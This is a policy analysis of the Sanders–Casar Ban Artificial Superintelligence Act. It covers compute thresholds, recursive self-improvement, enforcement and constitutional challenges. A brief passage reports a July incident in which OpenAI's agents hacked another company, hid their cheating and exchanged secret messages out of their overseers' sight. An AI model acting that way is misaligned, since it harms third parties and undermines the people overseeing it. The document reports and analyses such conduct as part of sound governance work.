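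Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But the following month, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless things changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the phrase loosely.

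AI can automate much of research without speeding it up much. Suppose AI took over 26% of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and finished it instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A larger speedup would require AI to also speed up the work that people still lead. Researchers also wait for experiments to run, and writing code faster does not shorten a training run that needs three weeks on the available chips.

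Developers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The models are far better now, so the trial does not show how AI affects programmers' speed today, but it is a good reason for a statute not to rely on developers' beliefs about their own productivity. A drafter could replace "greatly accelerate" with a stated multiple, such as twice the rate of progress that the same staff and chips would achieve without AI, and have outside evaluators estimate whether it has been reached.

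### The objection that the bill bans models already in use

Reason argues that the sponsors have in effect conceded that their bill would outlaw today's leading models. In their press release of 23 September, Sanders and Casar described current models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities, and either would be enough to outlaw a model. Reason adds that it hardly matters whether METR's doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, because the bill doesn't attach that qualifier to "automate".

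A prosecutor would have to prove what a particular system can do, and a court would give little weight to a press release. The July escape is better evidence. OpenAI's agents hacked another company and tried to hide their cheating, which suggests that models already had both the hacking and deception traits. Based on the wording that journalists have reported, the objection is probably right about the leading models.

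The sponsors may have intended the bill to cover existing models. People who think that companies are already losing control of their models may want this, and Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies make them more advanced. Casar's assurance in Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems is compatible with this reading, since a speech recogniser or a weather model would stay legal. But the general-purpose models people use for writing and programming can also hack and do research, so the bill may still pause the AI that most voters know.

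The word "possess" would extend the ban beyond the companies. Anyone who had downloaded the weights of a model with a listed trait would be breaking the law, unless it gave them time to delete the copy. So would a university that kept a copy to study the model's dangers. A drafter who wants to stop the companies should limit the ban on possession to people who know what the model can do, and exempt authorised safety research.

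Another possibility is to remove the trait. In the 3 September summary, Sen. Sanders's office proposed that the new agency supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which implies that a company could repair a model and keep it. Current techniques may not be able to do this. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models from which certain facts had supposedly been removed and briefly trained them on related facts. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before the removal. Research ability would be even harder to remove, because it consists of writing code, reading papers and analysing results, which customers pay for.

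### How to calculate training compute

A limit on training compute avoids most of these arguments about ability. The developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data in advance, so it can work out whether the limit applies before training starts. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI systems, which its section-by-section summary defines, according to Stan, as those trained with 10^25 or more operations.

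The standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens, the estimate is

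6 × (100 × 10^9) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations.

An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a realistic average. At that rate, 10,000 of them do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a large company.

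The formula is close enough for most purposes. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

The formula can give misleading results for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the bill's limit. Counting all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10^25, six times the limit. The smaller number is closer to the operations the chips carried out, so the statute should count operations performed and leave the formula to guidance.

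### Three rules, two thresholds

The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25, but with much milder consequences. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can still train and sell the model, and can also contest the presumption. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and requires developers of models above it to take part in the government's testing.

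| Rule | Threshold | Consequence above it | Time on 10,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, S. 5493 | 10^25 | Development pauses until the new department has its rules in place | 29 days |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing, incident reports and security | 29 days |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | 10^26 | Compulsory government testing | About 290 days |

Europe's choice of 10^25 is therefore weak support for using the same threshold in a pause. If a harmless model exceeds the EU's threshold, the company has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas under the American bill it would have to stop the work.

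The limit is also no longer close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. Far fewer were above 10^26, and one of the first was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Both counts must be higher now. Any total rests on estimates because companies seldom publish their training compute, and a drafter can find the latest estimates in Epoch's public database of models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

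A pause at 10^25 would therefore apply to at least dozens of developers' projects, including new models no better than the ones people used in 2023. A pause at 10^26 would apply to fewer companies but let some very capable models through. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected this to add a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a company could escape the rule without changing anything, because a rival's larger run would raise the threshold.

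### Why the same number buys more each year

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace it falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a model that requires 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in early 2029. A company could then train it just below the bill's limit. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rivalled the leading American models of its day on many tests but would not have counted as advanced AI under the bill.

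Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a shortcut that takes less computing. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several small open models on them. It reported that one with 32 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on a range of benchmarks. The extra training took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. If a law counts only the computing used to train the small model, the developer gets much of the benefit of the large model's training without reporting that training.

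Companies can also use computing power after training, when people use the model, and a limit on training would not cover that. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in September 2024 that results on hard problems improve when a model works on them for longer. A 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so the 10^25 operations that would train it could instead produce 50 trillion tokens. A developer could stop training just short of the limit and then run thousands of copies to do research.

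Legislators have found partial answers. The EU's law counts the computing used to fine-tune a model and to generate artificial training data, and it lets the Commission designate models below the threshold as risky on other grounds. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for distillation cost more than $5 million. S. 2938 includes a procedure for updating its definition, which the Secretary of Energy could use to change the threshold. A law could address heavy use by requiring operators to report any large group of agents working on AI research, whatever the model's size.

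Lowering the limit every year would keep up with better algorithms, but it would gradually extend the restrictions to small companies and universities. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and their threshold of eight chips shows how low the limit could fall. Eight H100s running for a year at 40% of peak speed perform about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the bill's limit.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute works best as a first filter for identifying models that deserve closer inspection. Sara Hooker is more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Both positions count against making compute the sole test of a crime. The case for a compute limit is stronger for a temporary pause, since Congress needs a rule that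 works on the first day and a numerical limit is the only kind that needs no new tests. The pause would be more accurate if companies could get an exemption for a model that evaluators had found harmless.

### Casar's "skinny bill"

Casar has since proposed a narrower measure on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The day after METR published its assessment, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority for the new Congress, and he thought it might win some Republican votes. Until there was better control, he said, "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated".

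When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill. That doesn't help much because, as Reason notes, S. 5493 mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The research trait is the closest thing to a definition, but it covers what a model can do, while Casar seems to want to restrict what companies do with the model.

Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. In California, lawmakers introduced a package on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

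Reps. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, want to measure automated AI research before anyone bans it. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test how well frontier models do AI research by themselves. Evaluators could also ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of "work completed without human review". Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked for help in developing tools to pace automated AI development. The bill would not restrict this research, but a ban on it would require the figures the bill would collect.

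### Separating self-improvement from AI-assisted coding

Anthropic's engineers would have to give up the way they work to comply with a ban on using AI to develop AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The practice also predates the current alarm. In 2022 Anthropic used its Constitutional AI method, a form of self-improvement in the plain sense, to make a model less harmful by having it criticise and revise its own answers and then training it on the results.

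Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a harder case. In May 2025 the company announced that the system, which runs on Gemini models, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini. The change cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An AI had improved the process used to train its successors, but engineers chose the problem and decided whether to use the answer.

The skinny bill would therefore need to define the point at which people stop making the decisions. One workable definition is that an AI system chooses changes to how a frontier model is trained and makes them, and the resulting model takes over some of the research, all without a named person approving each step. The ban should cover work on any frontier model, not just the system's own successor. Otherwise, two companies could avoid it by having each company's model improve the other's.

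| Activity | Does the model have S. 5493's research trait? | Would the three-part definition forbid the activity? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer accepts code that a model suggests | Only if automating part of the process is enough | No |
| An agent runs an experiment that a researcher chose | Only if automating part of the process is enough | No |
| AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training and engineers adopt the change | Only if automating part of the process is enough | No |
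| Agents choose and adopt changes, their new model joins the research, and staff read a weekly summary | Yes | Yes |
| A model trains its successor, which replaces it as the researcher | Yes | Yes |

Approval is the weak point of this definition, because people can approve things they have not understood. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times their 2024 level, according to the same filing. If an engineer could read a day's code in 20 minutes in 2024, reading a day's code at the same pace would now take more than 15 hours. A company could have a person approve every change and still leave the decisions to its models.

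The law could require approval less often but make it more demanding. A company might need approval only when it starts a large training run and when it gives a new model control over research. The person responsible would have to explain in writing what had changed since the last model and what the tests had found, and outside auditors could question them. The law could also limit the share of a company's research computing that agents may use without further permission. Inspectors could check this share because computing clusters usually record which account started each job, though a company would have to give its agents separate accounts.

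The drafter also has to decide how to treat safety research. Companies hope to use AI to find flaws in their models and ways to control them, and a strict ban would slow that work too. An exemption would be easy to abuse, since an experiment that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more capable. Khanna's approach, in which an agency approves the activity, would at least let an official review the experiment before it began.

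A company could comply with all of this and still build a superintelligence. Its researchers could keep making the decisions and train ever larger models, which would not legally count as self-improvement. The skinny bill would probably make that process slower and easier to monitor, but only a limit on training compute or on the abilities of the finished model could stop it.

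## What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The Sanders–Casar bill combines a ban, a pause, a licensing system and prison terms. The pause would begin immediately, but a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to write the rules that end it, approve new models and supervise the destruction of forbidden ones. Many of the bill's practical problems arise because the pause would start before the department exists.

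### From announcement to S. 5493

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 with a short summary and introduced it on 23 September. It is S. 5493, and the text as introduced in the Senate is on govinfo. Casar sits in the House, which would need a companion bill with its own number.

The bill has not become law. Reports of its introduction named no committee and no sponsors beyond Sanders and Casar. The bill might have gone to the Commerce Committee, which has Sanders's data center bill, or to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which handles the organisation of the executive branch. Congress.gov lists the committee, the cosponsors and any hearing. The sponsors narrowed at least one definition between the announcement and the introduction, so other details in the September summary may not match the bill's text.

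### The forbidden acts

According to Reason, the bill bans developing, possessing, funding and deploying systems with a precursor trait. For superintelligence itself, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed only developing and deploying, and Stan describes the introduced text in much the same way. Under a literal reading, someone who stole a finished superintelligence and merely stored it would violate only the ban on systems with a precursor trait. That would usually be enough for a conviction, since a superintelligence would almost certainly have at least one of the traits.

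The ban on funding extends the bill to people who don't develop models themselves. It would probably cover a venture fund that pays for a training run, and perhaps a cloud company that supplies chips on credit. It is less clear whether it would cover a customer whose subscription helps pay for the next model, or a pension fund that owns shares. A drafter could limit the offence to people who know their money will pay for a forbidden system.

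Federal laboratories may be outside the ban. The ban described in the September summary applies to any "person or entity", but courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). The word "entity" might overcome that presumption, but expressly binding federal agencies would be much safer. ControlAI's British draft expressly binds the Crown. Without such a provision, the Pentagon might be able to continue work forbidden to everyone else, which is the authorised monopoly that Ball feared.

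### An imaginary company on the first day

Suppose a company called Larch sells a frontier model, Larch 4. Its engineers use a stronger model, Larch 5, to plan and run much of their research. Larch trained both with more than 10^25 operations, so both count as advanced AI. The company is also halfway through training a smaller model.

Larch 5 has the research trait, so the staff would have to stop using it on the day the ban took effect. Larch could not keep the model either, because possession would also be illegal. Under the September summary, the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but it would not exist on the first day. If Larch deleted the model by itself, prosecutors might suspect it of hiding something. Federal law already sets a prison term of up to 20 years for destroying records to obstruct an investigation. Deleting the model without that intent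 would not be a crime under that law, but Larch's executives would want evidence of their intent. They would probably take the model offline, encrypt it and ask the Justice Department for written instructions, though Larch would still technically possess it.

A grace period would solve this. In December 2018, the federal firearms bureau banned bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court later struck down the ban for reasons unrelated to the grace period. The AI bill could give companies a similar period and name an existing agency to supervise until the department opens.

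Larch 4 is harder to classify. The pause applies to development, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a requirement for approval before deployment that would come after the new safety rules. So Larch could apparently keep selling a finished model during the pause, unless the model has a listed trait. If Larch 4 can get around restrictions to hack into computers, as the leading models probably can, Larch would have to withdraw its main product immediately.

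The half-trained model has used 6 × 10^24 operations. It isn't advanced AI yet, so Larch might be able to continue training to just under 10^25 and release it. A prosecutor could argue that Larch was developing advanced AI from the moment it planned a longer run. The statute should settle whether the limit applies to planned or completed training.

The bill should also settle whether updates count as development. Companies often give a model more training to fix a security flaw, and a strict pause would prevent Larch from fixing Larch 4 that way. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. That allowance would be far too generous here, because if Larch 4 took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, a third would be about 1.7 × 10^25, more than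 the bill's limit for an entire model. An allowance of 1% would be 5 × 10^23, which leaves room for repairs but not for a new generation.

### What would end the pause

The sponsors present the pause as a way to hold companies to promises they have already made. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes commitments by Meta and OpenAI to halt development if their technology exceeded their ability to operate it safely, and a similar 2023 commitment by Anthropic. These commitments left each company to decide when to stop. Casar objects, according to Roll Call, that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk.

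According to Stan, the bill's pause would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The September summary had a looser condition for the agency, that it be "up and running", and also called for rules and a process for reviewing models. Neither account gives a deadline.

A reasonable guess is that the pause would last two to five years, unless Congress allows the department to issue temporary rules quickly. The Department of Homeland Security opened 60 days after President George W. Bush signed the law that created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies. A Department of AI would have to hire most of its experts from companies that pay far more than the cap of roughly $200,000 on ordinary federal salaries. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because Republican senators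 wanted Congress to change the bureau's structure first. The new department would also have to write rules. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average.

It could also last indefinitely. A president can decline to nominate a secretary, the Senate can refuse to confirm one, and Congress can withhold funding. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. Although a court can order an agency to issue a rule that a statute requires, it cannot order a president to nominate anyone. If "fully staffed" means that every post is filled, almost no federal department would meet the requirement at any given time.

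The opposite failure is at least as likely. A president who opposed the pause could quickly appoint like-minded officials, have them publish short, lenient rules and declare that both conditions had been met. Even weak rules could satisfy the reported condition that the rules be clear.

Larch would have strong reasons to lobby for this. At $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. Larch could recover some of that by using the chips to run Larch 4, if that were still legal, or by renting them out.

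A drafter could define "staffed" as having a confirmed secretary and a stated number of qualified evaluators, and list the subjects the rules must cover. Congress would still have to decide what happens if the department misses a deadline. If the pause lapsed, companies would only have to outwait the government, but if it continued, a hostile president or Senate could keep it in force by doing nothing. As a compromise, Congress could let an existing agency approve individual projects under temporary standards after two years.

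### Charters, plans and approvals

After the pause, Larch would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The closest federal parallel is banking, where the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charters and examines national banks and can restrict who runs them. A similar charter would let the department supervise Larch as a company, including its security and managers, as well as each of its models. It's unclear whether the charter would replace Larch's state incorporation or simply add a licence to it. The charter requirement might also cover a phone company that includes Larch 4 in a subscription, and a university that trains a large model but is not a company.

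The department would write the rules for individual projects, with technical advice from a board of AI experts. According to Roll Call, those rules would have to require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The board would be advisory, so the secretary could presumably overrule it.

If Larch only has to submit a plan, and doesn't need approval, it could begin training the next day. The Food and Drug Administration's rule for new drugs is a useful middle course. A company may begin human trials 30 days after it submits a plan unless the agency objects. For AI, the plan could also set points during training at which Larch must stop and test the model.

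Larch would have spent the money before final approval, so officials would be under pressure to approve the result. Nuclear power had this problem. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never went into commercial operation, largely because state and county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Regulators later created a combined licence that settles most questions before construction. An AI regulator cannot settle as much in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until a company has trained it.

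The word "public" may let a developer use a model internally without approval. Suppose Larch trains Larch 6 under a valid plan and keeps it for its own researchers. If the model has no listed trait, the ban on internal deployment does not apply, and if only public deployment requires approval, Larch can use the model without approval. Many supporters of the bill worry most about this kind of internal use. A drafter could close the gap by requiring approval before any use except testing.

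### Removing abilities and destroying systems

According to the September summary, the department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, while a company could apparently repair a system that has only a dangerous trait. But a company must possess a model to repair it, and the introduced text makes it illegal to possess a system with such a trait. Unless the text exempts supervised repairs, Larch could not lawfully begin repairs. Even with an exemption, the department would need to check whether a little retraining brings the ability back.

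Destroying a model requires finding every copy. If Larch 5 has a trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes, it takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Larch would have copies in several data centers, as well as backups and versions saved during training. Inspectors could compare the company's storage records with its access logs and watch staff erase the files or the encryption keys that make them readable, but they could not be certain that nobody had taken a copy home.

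The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy AI models before. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A sworn statement was reasonable for a small app, but the department would need stronger evidence of deletion for a system that it considered a threat to humanity.

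Larch would still have its code, its data and the people who know how to use them. If Larch 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, 100,000 H100 chips could repeat the training in about 87 days, at the speed the earlier estimates assumed. So the department would need to monitor the company's large computing clusters after destroying a model. It would also have to look for smaller models that Larch had trained on Larch 5's outputs.

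Destroying the model also removes the main evidence of a crime. A defendant accused of building a superintelligence would want experts to test it. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), the Supreme Court asked whether defendants could get comparable evidence elsewhere when the state had not preserved theirs, which would be impossible with a unique model. The law could let experts for both sides test the model in a secure facility before the department destroys it.

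### Prison and dissolution

People who violated the act could go to prison for up to 20 years. Entities would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Lawyers usually use that phrase to mean a court-ordered dissolution of the company, and Ganglani (2026) reads it that way in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post on a personal technology blog. Both penalties would also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the law. If Larch split a large training run between two subsidiaries to stay under the limit, it could be guilty even if neither half reached 10^25 operations.

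The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, Reason reports. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. Suppose tests halfway through training show that Larch's new model can do most of the company's research, and a manager reads the results but continues the training. The manager could be guilty without intending to build a forbidden system. But a manager who never ordered the tests might be only careless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The bill would then give companies an incentive not to test. A separate duty to test, with a penalty for failing to, would remove that incentive.

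Federal courts can already dissolve an enterprise under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), the main federal law against organised crime, while making "due provision for the rights of innocent persons". In Larch's case, these would include its customers, most of its staff and its creditors. A dissolved company normally sells its assets to pay its debts, so Larch's chips might go to a competitor. The bill would need to exclude forbidden models from that sale.

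A mistaken dissolution is hard to undo. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, gave up its right to audit public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm. A court could avoid such a collapse by putting Larch under an outside manager, with its training clusters switched off, until the appeals were over.

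If dissolution is the only penalty available, prosecutors will often leave late reports and minor breaches unpunished. The sponsors' announcement lists no fines or other lesser penalties, although the introduced text may add some. Fines for each day of violation, like the $1 million a day in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, would be easier to use.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe the bill's 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years in prison for anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority. The sponsors' figure does match the penalty for helping the weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power.

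| Offence | State of mind | Prison term | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life | 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272(b) |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Willful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years | 18 U.S.C. 832(a) |
| Building or running a reactor without a licence | Willful | Up to 10 years, or life with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country | 42 U.S.C. 2131 and 2272(a) |
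| Violating the Sanders–Casar bill | Intentional or reckless | Up to 20 years | S. 5493 |

The AI bill covers a broader range of mental states than these laws. A physicist who carelessly helped a weapons programme without knowing what it was would not be guilty of developing an atomic weapon, but a programmer who ignored clear warnings could be guilty under S. 5493. The Atomic Energy Act also defines a weapon by its principal purpose, whereas a company might build a model with a forbidden trait for an ordinary commercial purpose, such as helping customers with spreadsheets.

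For most AI companies, the law on reactors is the better comparison, because a reactor is a useful but dangerous machine that a company may build with permission, as advanced AI would be after the pause. The bill's maximum sentence of 20 years is twice the usual maximum for unlicensed nuclear work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a company's licence, which ends its nuclear business but not the company itself. Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone will find 20 years lenient for building it, but that maximum is much harder to defend for possessing a model with one listed trait.

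### Finding a violation inside a company

OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, although its agents had exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages on systems it controlled. An outside regulator without access to those systems would probably have taken longer.

Large training runs are the easiest violations to find because they use thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks, leaving purchase records and power bills. Using a finished model is much easier to hide. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of 25 H100 chips, or four ordinary servers. If Larch secretly kept Larch 5, an inspector who watched only Larch's electricity use could not detect one running copy. Thousands of copies doing research would be more visible, but they could look like ordinary customer traffic.

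The September summary tasks the department with monitoring frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which implies access to companies' models before release. The summary does not list the powers needed for that, such as subpoenas, entry to data centers or access to computing logs, though S. 5493 itself may contain them. If not, Sanders could copy the subpoena and inspection powers in his data center bill. Permanent inspectors at AI companies would also help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every operating nuclear plant, and there are far fewer leading AI companies than plants.

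Inspectors would sometimes need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors could not search a business without one if the owner objected. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four and refused to add hotels. AI companies might not qualify for the exception either, at least at first. The bill could let judges issue inspection warrants quickly, without evidence of a crime, and make consent to inspections a condition of a charter.

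Employees are probably the best source of information. Dozens of people would know that Larch was still using Larch 5, and an employee who stayed silent and kept working on it could go to prison. But many employees of AI companies own shares, which could become worthless if a report led to the company's dissolution. Legal protection against dismissal would not make up for that loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. The AI bill could offer a similar reward, paid from a public fund because a dissolved company may have nothing left.

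The law would work only if the executive branch wanted to enforce it. The president could presumably fire the secretary, the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and the president could pardon anyone convicted. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more people. A drafter could let state attorneys general sue AI companies directly.

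### Constitutional challenges

After vagueness, the most serious constitutional objection companies could raise is probably free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. A researcher could argue that a ban on developing or possessing a model punishes writing and keeping code. The government would reply that it is regulating what the system does. Another appeals court accepted that kind of argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The government's argument is stronger for model weights, which people cannot read, than for source code or research papers. The trait of deceiving humans is more open to a free speech challenge, because a court might see it as a rule about what a system may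 say.

Requiring approval before release raises a related problem if courts treat a model or its outputs as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films because it guaranteed neither a prompt decision nor prompt review by a judge. Congress could easily reduce the risk of a similar ruling by giving the department a deadline and letting a company that is denied approval go to court at once.

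Larch could also demand compensation for Larch 5, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. But in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down their cedar trees, without paying for the trees, to stop a disease from spreading to apple orchards. Destroying a dangerous model resembles that case. Larch's claim would be much stronger if the department kept the model for its own use, since in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court required payment when the government took raisins from farmers. Disclosing the plans that companies submit could also lead to claims. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that an agency may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential.

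The Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal at the time. Prosecutors therefore could not charge Larch's staff with training Larch 5 before the law existed, but they could charge them with keeping it afterwards. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against possessing alcohol as applied to a man who had bought his legally before the ban.

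Congress could probably ban private possession of an AI model, even one a hobbyist keeps at home, under its power to regulate interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home-grown supplies affect the national market. AI models have a closer connection to interstate trade through the chips, data and cloud services that developers buy.

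Companies might also object that Congress had given the department too much of its lawmaking power, particularly if the department's rules decided what counts as a crime. The Court has allowed this when Congress sets limits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug after considering factors that Congress had listed. People who made the banned drug could go to prison. The AI bill would be safest from this objection if Congress likewise listed what the department must consider before it tightens a rule that carries a prison term.

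## Making a ban hold outside the United States

A Department of AI could order a company in California to stop a training run, but it would have no power over a company in Hangzhou. Opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill say a domestic ban would therefore give up the American lead without removing the danger. Supporters reply that an American halt would slow the whole field and make a treaty easier to reach.

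### The race objection and the replies to it

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, said the bill would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks". Trump takes a similar view. He said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and, according to Roll Call, added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

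The United States' lead over China seems to be a matter of months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The estimate is from 2025, and outsiders can't measure the gap exactly because companies often keep their strongest models private for a while.

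Catching up is easier than overtaking, because a developer that is behind can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, their progress would slow during an American pause once they had no better models to copy. If they don't, a long pause would probably end with China ahead.

One reply to the objection is that the United States holds most of the advanced computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, though the dataset covered only part of the world's total. On those figures, China would continue the race with a fifth of the American capacity. But a company with idle clusters would want to rent them out, perhaps to a foreign developer, and Nvidia would look for buyers abroad. In December 2025 Trump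 said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The American share of computing can delay foreign developers only if Washington restricts both chip exports and remote access to chips, and the delay will shrink as China's own chip industry grows.

Supporters also argue that a country that has already stopped can ask others to stop without seeming to want to trick them into falling behind. This works only if the others can see that it has stopped. The Sanders–Casar bill may not bind federal agencies, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect the Pentagon of carrying on in secret. Stopping first would also weaken the American bargaining position, because China would get a halt without giving anything in return. The United States would keep some leverage if it could credibly threaten to resume.

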